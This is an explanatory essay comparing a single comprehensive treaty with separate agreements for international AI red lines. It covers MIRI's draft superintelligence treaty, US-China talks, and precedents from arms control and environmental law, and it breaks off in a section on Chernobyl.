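# International AI Red Lines: One Comprehensive Treaty or Separate Agreements

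## What the choice between one treaty and several agreements involves

International AI red lines are limits on artificial intelligence that states agree no one may cross. Proposals range from a rule that software may never launch nuclear weapons to a ban on building systems more capable than any human. A government or coalition that wants several of these limits can seek a comprehensive treaty, a single binding instrument that covers all of them and that each state accepts or refuses as a whole. Or it can pursue piecemeal adoption, in which states negotiate separate agreements, often at different times and in different forums, such as UN conferences, summits or bilateral dialogues.

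Officials sometimes call for a general framework and specific limits in the same speech. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states should work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also urged states to open talks on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A diplomat who supports all three demands still has to decide whether to negotiate them together or separately.

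### Four red lines and how they differ

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines that forbid uses of AI from those that forbid behaviours. A limit on uses binds the people who deploy a system. A police force, for example, may own software that could follow everyone in a public square but have no right to use it that way. A limit on behaviours binds the designers, who must build the system so that it will not do the forbidden thing even when a user tells it to. Some proposals go further and forbid any system that has a certain capability. Four examples show how much the limits vary in who has to agree and in verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement.

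A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI concerns very few states, since only nine have nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the leaders of two of them, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use the weapons. Nuclear-armed states were less supportive in a wider forum, the UN General Assembly. Its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control over nuclear command systems, passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that all nine nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the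 text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems. Verification looks very hard because states isolate these systems and disclose almost nothing about them. It is also unclear whether it counts as human control if an officer with minutes to decide simply approves whatever the machine recommends.

Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Many states and some armed groups can build them, so a useful ban needs many members, including the big military powers. Wide membership may be within reach, since the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The big powers look harder to bring in. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia holds that the existing laws of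 war cover the subject. Counting weapons, as inspectors once counted missiles, would reveal little about compliance, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be the same machine running different software.

The proposed limit on biological weapons applies to AI systems that help someone make them. Every state with a capable developer would have to enforce it, because people anywhere could use a single model released without safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the weapons themselves since 1972, but it has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls violations of it notorious. The AI limit is easier to check in one respect, because testers can put dangerous questions to a model and read its answers, whereas nobody can question a hidden laboratory. But a model that passes such a test may still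 give dangerous answers later, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The OECD post doubts that developers of current language models can show that their systems will stay within a line, but it would still put the burden of proof on them. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would do the same.

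The last example is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across the board, or on systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation. The states that matter are those with leading developers or a place in the chip supply chain. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, addressed his appeal for red lines to these countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). They are few, but they compete with one another, and one holdout with enough chips could defeat the ban's purpose. Verification could rely on tracking physical hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies on monitoring AI chips, and says large data centres should be easy to find because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. *The Nuclear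 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the wider argument that chips could serve the same role in AI controls as fissile material does in nuclear controls. However, monitoring chips shows how much computing someone does and much less about what the resulting system will do. Arms inspectors traditionally rely on physical measurements that experts on all sides can confirm, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

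A single treaty would have to accommodate all these memberships and methods in one text. Separate agreements could match each limit with the states and inspections it needs. But the United States and China matter to all four limits, so a coalition seeking separate agreements would have to persuade both governments to accept each one.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known demand for such limits, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, does not specify whether they should be set in one treaty or several agreements. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories and over 50 organisations. By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and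 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories urged governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and wanted the lines to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not say what the lines should be. The organisers list possible examples, including the four above, but endorse none and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. In the workshops they have held since the launch, six areas have kept coming up, a wide range for one negotiation: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

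"International agreement" can mean a treaty, several treaties or a political declaration. The organisers seem never to have expected a finished treaty by the end of 2026, since their timetable proposes for that date either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. They do lean toward one instrument, saying that "any future treaty" should combine a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. The OECD post written to accompany the call leaves the form more open. It suggests a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later instruments, but it also allows for declarations and bilateral deals. The ambiguity probably helped to gather signatures, since people who disagree about the form could sign the same sentence, but negotiators will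 have to settle the form.

Governments are about to miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a risk management framework (UN News, carried by allAfrica, 2026), which he wanted ready within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Two months earlier, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The published list includes no American or Chinese signatories.

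The call's organisers have meanwhile narrowed their aim. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with AI Safety Connect, puts one limit ahead of the rest: no recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until developers can do it safely. The statement says its list of priorities is not exhaustive, but it reads like a decision about what should come first.

### Scope and timing

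Arguments about one treaty or several tend to conflate scope and timing. Scope is whether the limits go into one text or several, and timing is whether states agree on them all at once or in sequence. States have tried all four combinations. Advice to governments to "start small" is about timing, and is compatible with a single treaty that grows. A coalition can also insist on settling everything together and still write the result into several texts.

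| | All at once | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980), with protocols added up to 2003 |
| Many instruments | The four Geneva conventions on the law of the sea (1958) | Nuclear agreements from 1963: the hotline, the partial test ban, later the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |

The negotiators of the 1982 convention worked toward a package deal, in which nothing is agreed until everything is and no party may accept only some parts. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead lets states choose among its parts. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, which are attached or later instruments that add specific obligations. Each protocol covers a kind of weapon or its remains.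 Three date from 1980, one on blinding lasers from 1995, and one on explosive remnants of war from 2003. A state needs to accept only two of the five to join. Although the CCW is formally one instrument, its members can therefore choose among its limits almost as freely as if the protocols were separate treaties.

Scope determines which parts a state can refuse without losing the rest, while timing affects when negotiators have to face the hardest question. A coalition could want a firm answer on one and care little about the other.

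### How an agreement becomes binding

After negotiators agree on a text, each later step gives reluctant states another chance to stay out or weaken the agreement.

By signing a treaty, a government shows that it supports the text and intends to consider joining. Signing does not usually bind the state to carry out the treaty, but the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, normally after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A comprehensive treaty puts every limit to a single vote, so senators who object to one clause can block all the limits. With separate treaties, one can fail while others pass, but supporters have to win a two-thirds vote each time.

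A treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, and its drafters decide what that requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications and took effect in April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. If an AI treaty required ratification by the United States and China, either could keep it from ever taking effect, but without that requirement the treaty might bind other states and not the leading developers.

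A reservation is a declaration a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty to exclude or change a provision's legal effect on that state. International law allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they contradict its purpose. Reservations help more states join, but they can also undo a package deal, since a state could keep the concessions it won and reject those it made. The drafters of the 1982 convention barred nearly all reservations for that reason.

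Under a consensus rule, a decision passes unless a party formally objects, so a single party can block it. In November 2026 this rule kept the CCW's 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", Løvold reports, so the parties settled on "elaborate" and left the legal status of the result undecided. The General Assembly can outvote objectors, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind them. A coalition can also leave a blocked forum and write its own treaty, as supporters of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty did without the largest military powers.

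Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and promises to give notice of missile tests, reduce suspicion without limiting capabilities. The General Assembly's nuclear resolution calls for such measures and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming human control. States can often adopt confidence-building measures quickly because no state has to give anything up. For the same reason, people disagree about whether these measures are progress toward a red line or a substitute for one.

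### What the evidence has to decide

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty rely on issue linkage, which makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. A government with little interest in limiting autonomous weapons might accept the limit in return for something it wants, such as access to computing power or a binding check on a rival's most advanced systems. Opponents expect the hardest issue to delay the easier ones. In their view, a rule on nuclear launch, where the United States and China have already agreed on common wording, would wait years for a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States resist. Both effects are possible, and the question is which conditions produce each. In the long negotiations over the law of the sea, governments tried both designs on much the same subject.

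A second dispute is over how a narrow agreement affects the politics that follow. It may build trust and working habits that make the next limit easier. It may instead cause pressure relief, the loss of political demand for a stronger limit after a weaker one has passed. People on both sides usually cite the nuclear agreements of 1963, so what happened after them is worth examining closely.

A comprehensive treaty may take so long that the technology has moved on before it binds anyone. Separate agreements, negotiated one at a time, can put some limits in place sooner. But if negotiators start with the easiest ones, the limit on superintelligence will come last, even though it may be needed before the others.

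It is also unclear how much the form of an agreement matters to the states most likely to refuse. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a modest resolution on military AI that, according to the United Nations, arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva. The United States voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that such resolutions are a step toward a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". If a government objects even to informal talks as a step toward a global regime, dividing a treaty into smaller agreements may not win its support.

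## The case for one comprehensive treaty

Most people who have drafted a comprehensive AI treaty want to stop the development of superintelligence. They believe that one developer anywhere could endanger everyone, so an agreement that leaves out even one country or method may protect nobody. Their drafts combine limits on training, chips and research with inspections and penalties, but do not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command systems. An argument for these drafts may therefore not support a treaty on every red line.

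### What the MIRI draft would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Its parties would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the practical limits apply to computing. During training, chips use large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. Developers measure the computing this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

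| Computing used | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved techniques and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs of a size that leading developers already carry out. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. States could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

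Verification starts with the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. On MIRI's fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore run experiments but would struggle to train a banned model.

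The clusters may be harder to find than to count. MIRI expects that states could fairly easily locate sites with 10,000 chips, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach the banned level in about four months.

At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

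The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If it had broken the rules, the treaty's Executive Council could demand more monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, including those of states that never joined. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

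The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Other states would therefore have to join or face pressure. Their main incentive to join would be access to AI chips, which parties would by default refuse to sell to outsiders.

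A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order. But the council acts only by consensus, so as the text stands the United States or China could veto a search of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the other. Under the draft, these services are expected to operate alongside the inspections.

### Other proposals and where they stand

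*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, and suggested a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which would give states without an AI industry a reason to join. The paper expressly left political feasibility aside. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended both the laboratory and the training cap, along with a rule that companies show a large system to be safe before they build it.

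Miotti also drafted the cap as a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would take effect after any two ratifications, which makes it easy to start, but those two states might have no AI industry. The treaty also puts off the hardest part, verifying compliance, because the parties would only commit to negotiate in good faith over an agency to do it.

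*A Narrow Path* sets out a longer plan in three phases. In the first, countries adopt laws and build institutions that prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. An essay in TIME proposes a more permissive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let developers continue if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of a model was below a set level, such as 0.002 per cent.

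Governments are not negotiating any of these texts. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has simplified the demand. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) asks for a ban enforced through export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing, and does not mention a joint laboratory. It also concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation.

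Some national legislators have taken up the idea. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and make it American policy to seek international agreements against it, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That month, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to support a similar ban. The government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

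### Building the inspections once

Different limits on AI development could rely on much of the same verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments decide to. It argues that people who doubt the danger of losing control of AI should want this too, because the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and conflict between states.

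One register of chips and one inspectorate could serve a ban on superintelligence, a ban on unsupervised self-improvement and a rule about models that help to make biological weapons. If states negotiated three treaties with three inspectorates, they would have to settle access to the same data centres three times, with the same disputes over trade secrets and military sites each time.

The saving depends on how far inspectors can check a limit by monitoring large-scale computing. They could not use a register of data centres to determine whether an officer or a program controls a missile launch. The computer in an armed drone is far too small to count as a cluster under the MIRI draft. Rules on missile launches and armed drones would need their own inspections, even in a comprehensive treaty.

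The biological case falls in between, because inspectors could test new models for dangerous knowledge before release but would also have to watch how people use existing models. According to the MIRI draft, it is much easier to verify whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. A shared inspection system is therefore a good reason to combine limits on how developers build AI in one treaty, but a weak reason to add limits on how armies use it.

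### Closing the alternatives

A strong argument for one comprehensive treaty is that developers could work around a narrower one. If a treaty bans one route to more capable AI and leaves another open, developers can move their money and staff to the open one, much as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their nuclear tests underground after a 1963 treaty banned them everywhere else.

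If states agreed only to cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would become less effective as algorithms and data improved. MIRI cites an estimate that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer who respected the cap could build a model that would have taken 27 times the cap at the start. After a little more than four years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², which 16 H100s can supply in a week. A single invention can also produce a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of progress at the estimated rate.

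This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computing. Other clauses close other routes:

- The lower limit on further training keeps developers from upgrading old models instead of building new ones.
- Restrictions on research into distributed training make it harder to split one large run among many small sites.
- The definition of AI extends beyond current methods, so nobody gains by inventing a technique that falls outside it.
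- Export rules make it harder to move the work to a country that has not joined.

A government that accepted the cap but refused the research limits would gain an advantage over every government that accepted both.

The displacement argument applies only where one activity can replace another. A rule that keeps software from launching nuclear weapons does not lead anyone to build a superintelligence, so the argument gives no reason to put those two limits in one treaty.

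A partial limit may be worth more than the argument implies, even when developers can substitute one input for another. MIRI cites another estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, on top of the threefold gain from algorithms. If both figures held, effective computing would grow 12- to 15-fold each year. A cap on computing alone would reduce that to about threefold, unless developers put so much more effort into algorithms that progress there sped up. The cap would become ineffective within a few years, but states could use that time to negotiate the research limits.

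A comprehensive treaty would not block every route to dangerous AI either. One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that governments cannot easily stop people from developing better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. MIRI accepts much of this objection, warning that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that its proposed agreement would not work well if such a method succeeded.

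### All or nothing

With a single treaty, governments cannot accept the clauses they like and refuse the rest. Under the MIRI draft, a state that wants large chip clusters must also accept inspections and research limits, and a state that withdraws must surrender or disable its clusters.

The MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty are both designed as packages, but neither has a clause on reservations. States could therefore try to use reservations to opt out of the parts they dislike, and other parties would have to contest each attempt. To keep the package whole, drafters would need to forbid reservations, as the Law of the Sea negotiators largely did.

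The main objection is that one unacceptable clause can lead a government to reject the whole treaty. Several clauses in the MIRI draft could do this. Limits on research would raise a constitutional question in the United States, where the courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed ideas as secret from the start. Governments would also have to admit foreign inspectors and accept that rivals might lawfully bomb their data centres. MIRI lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. A senator who supports tracking chips might vote against the treaty over any one of these. A state willing to register its data centres but not to open them to inspectors would stay out, and so would not register them either.

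People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about which clauses are essential. One sympathetic commenter on *A Narrow Path* said its rule against AI systems improving other AI systems was not worth including, because it would be either too unpopular or too weak to matter. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have since put a similar limit at the top of their list.

This objection matters more if a partial agreement is worth having. The failure of a treaty with large gaps would matter little to people who expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. But a limit addressing biological weapons or accidental nuclear launch would reduce the danger even if states agreed on nothing else, so people worried about those risks would lose a good deal without one.

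A single treaty also needs only one campaign, and each country has to ratify it only once. Political attention is scarce, and supporters might not win it again for a second or third agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", for example after an alarming near miss. A complete treaty text should be ready when that happens.

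The recent campaigns support only part of this. Miotti points to a politically broad alliance for prohibition that includes Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits. They united over a danger that anyone can describe in a sentence. It is much less clear that they would stay united over fifteen articles on chip clusters, whistleblowers and air strikes. Putting everything to a single vote also lets opponents concentrate their efforts on defeating it.

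### Keeping the text current

A detailed treaty can go out of date before it takes effect. In 2023, Miotti proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which was then roughly the scale of ChatGPT, and MIRI chose the same number two years later. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, a model trained within the cap in 2025 could match one that needed nine times as much computing in 2023.

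Both drafts allow for revision. Parties to Miotti's treaty would review the cap at least once a year. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would propose new thresholds, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two governments could also amend the treaty itself without the consent of other members. That makes revision fast, but every other state would have to accept future rules set by the United States and China, and some may refuse.

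Some assumptions would be harder to update than a number. MIRI's checks focus on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. Negotiators could not safely rely on that judgement now. If models already running can do much of the research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor what those models are doing, which MIRI says would be more invasive.

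### What MIRI concedes

In an appendix, the MIRI researchers write that they would expect "different aspects to likely be covered by different agreements". They point to nuclear weapons, where states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under one treaty in 1956, limited proliferation under a second that took effect in 1970, and cut American and Soviet arsenals under a third in 1991.

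To prevent displacement, the limits on chips, training and research have to operate at the same time, but states could arrange that with several treaties that take effect together. Shared verification doesn't require a single treaty either, since one agency can inspect for several, as the IAEA does. But separate treaties would let a government join one and ignore another, unless the drafters make each treaty conditional on the rest. Supporters would also need to secure several ratifications instead of one.

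The nuclear precedent also poses a timing problem for MIRI, because its three treaties took 35 years. If algorithms improve at anything like the rate MIRI cites, a cap on computing would be useless long before a limit on research arrived on that schedule. But MIRI does not expect states to adopt its full agreement at once either. It sketches a path that starts with joint promises by the United States and China. Until the later steps took effect, developers could still use the routes that the full agreement is meant to close.

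## The case for separate agreements, easiest first

People who favour separate agreements would first put into writing the limits that rival governments would accept now, in any forum that will take them, and keep negotiating over the rest. Much of their recent evidence comes from talks between the United States and China in 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing would accept

Before Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the two countries to slow AI development. Experts thought the leaders were unlikely to agree (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Campbell (2026, *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*) also expected no sweeping agreement but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. As these forecasts suggested, the summit ended without a formal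 AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree*).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that a US-China channel on AI is a confidence-building measure and should not be judged as arms control. It could lower the risk that a crisis escalates by accident, but it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it comes with no verification or enforcement. Both governments are reluctant to limit AI because they see it as a source of military advantage. Both also worry about how it could affect decisions on nuclear weapons, so they have a reason to talk even while they compete.

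American and Chinese security experts have described a crisis in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other has attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A working communication line between the two capitals could matter a great deal in those minutes.

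Analysts disagree about which limit should come next. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) favours limits on AI in the nuclear domain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The policy institute doubts that anyone can rebuild that kind of arms control among three nuclear "peers", and thinks smaller agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also advises against tackling all of AI governance at once, but would start with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American side has shown interest in this too. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Treasury Secretary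 Scott Bessent spoke after an earlier Trump-Xi summit in May of a protocol to keep such groups from obtaining AI models.

If governments started with a rule on nuclear launch, it would bind the American and Chinese militaries, although each may be giving up something it never wanted to do. A rule against misuse by criminals and terrorists would mainly restrict people whom both governments already want to stop. That makes it an attractive first agreement, but observers would learn little from it about whether either government will accept a limit on its own most advanced systems.

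### Which subjects rivals can discuss

Two research teams have tried to identify promising subjects more systematically. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, government policies and company papers. Bilingual researchers read each text line by line, marked every passage about a risk or a method of governance, and then graded how closely the two countries' positions matched. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on subjects such as the reliability of AI systems and how much users can find out about them.

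These results show common ground for a conversation, but they don't show that either government would accept a ban. A government can worry about unreliable AI and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, an executive order by Joe Biden. The team chose texts written for domestic audiences, which probably makes the overlap more believable, since neither government was trying to impress the other.

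In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined which research rivals could safely share. Joint research might help a rival build stronger systems, because some safety techniques also make a model more useful. It might also expose secrets or let a hostile participant plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues considered four areas of research and judged two particularly suitable for cooperation: verification methods and shared protocols.

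A Cold War exchange avoided these dangers. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

An agreement on biological weapons may be easy for diplomats to reach but difficult for scientists to carry out. The Tsinghua commentary recommends starting there, and no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing models for dangerous biological knowledge involves sensitive national security information. Two governments could quickly agree that models must not help terrorists and then find that they cannot show each other the test questions. Verification may be easier for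 scientists to work on together, even if it produces no headline agreement for years, and the harder limits depend on it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control agreements.

### Smaller negotiations

People who know the subject can negotiate a narrow agreement. For example, officers who run nuclear command systems can negotiate a launch rule without waiting for biologists to define a dangerous laboratory protocol. Fewer governments usually need to take part, which should also save time.

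Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, tested claims like these against the history of trade and environmental agreements. They use "centralisation" to mean putting an area of policy under a single international body. This differs slightly from putting every limit in a single treaty, but many of the advantages and disadvantages are similar.

Trade figures show how much slower a large negotiation can be. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties alone does not explain the delay, but supporters of separate agreements want to avoid wide agendas too. Narrow agreements can also be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse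 gases built on an existing climate treaty, yet it took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

Separate agreements also limit the damage when one fails. Cihon and colleagues warn that if a single global AI institution failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in better proposals that came later. Several bodies would all have to fail together to have the same effect. An institution that survives without achieving anything may be worse than one that collapses, because it can block attempts to replace it.

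A powerful state may also join part of an arrangement that it would reject as a whole. Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal to divide the rules on military AI into separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, liability for what they do, and limits on their use. The major powers could then ratify some of these treaties and not others. The drawback is that a government might accept the testing standards, refuse the limits on use, and still present itself as a responsible member of the regime.

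Early agreements can serve as models for later ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer copied its fixed targets and deadlines from an earlier convention on air pollution. Negotiators used the same approach at Kyoto in 1997, and most countries still frame their climate pledges that way. Copying saves work, but the method may not suit the new subject. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every part of an economy. Similarly, an incident hotline might be a good model for other hotlines but teach negotiators very little about inspecting a data centre.

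### Starting with the committed states

The most developed theory of starting small concerns which states join first. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have. They argued that this is rational because every agreement involves a trade-off between breadth (how many states belong) and depth (how much it requires of them). Admitting members in the right order can soften that trade-off.

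For example, suppose that five states are negotiating a limit on AI. On a scale of strictness from 0 (no limit) to 10, their preferences are 10, 9, 8, 5 and 3. Each state likes an outcome less the further it is from its own preference, and every decision needs consensus.

1. If all five negotiate together, the least willing state can refuse anything stricter than 3, so the limit settles at 3.
2. If the three keenest states negotiate alone, the least willing of them prefers 8, so the limit settles at 8.
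3. The fourth state, which prefers 5, must now choose between joining at 8 and having no limit at all. An agreement at 8 is three points from its preference and no agreement is five points away, so it joins.
4. Once inside, it would like to loosen the limit to 5. The founders refuse, and the consensus rule that would have weakened the text at the start now protects it.
5. The fifth state, which prefers 3, stays out, because 8 is further from its preference than 0 is.

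The theory predicts that an agreement built this way will often end up deeper than one negotiated among all the same states from the start. It may also end up with fewer members, as in the example. The founders could persuade the fifth state to join by offering members a benefit, such as access to advanced chips, if they could deny it to outsiders.

The theory fits some AI agreements better than others. A group that included the main chip-producing countries would have something valuable to withhold, but a group of states that wanted to ban autonomous weapons and made few of them would not, and the larger military powers could ignore it with little consequence. The example also assumes that a state outside the agreement faces no limit and does the members no harm. That assumption fails for superintelligence, because a single holdout might lead the members to abandon their own limits.

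The theory also gives only limited support to "easiest first". Downs and colleagues were explaining the order in which states join an agreement. Their reasoning favours a demanding text with a few committed members, so a coalition that follows it may have to begin with a hard limit. Starting with a mild text that every state can sign is close to the opposite strategy. If members then needed consensus to tighten that text, the least willing could keep it mild.

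### Two conventions after Chernobyl

The response to the Chernobyl disaster shows how fast governments can adopt narrow agreements, and what they may leave for later. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. It admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April.

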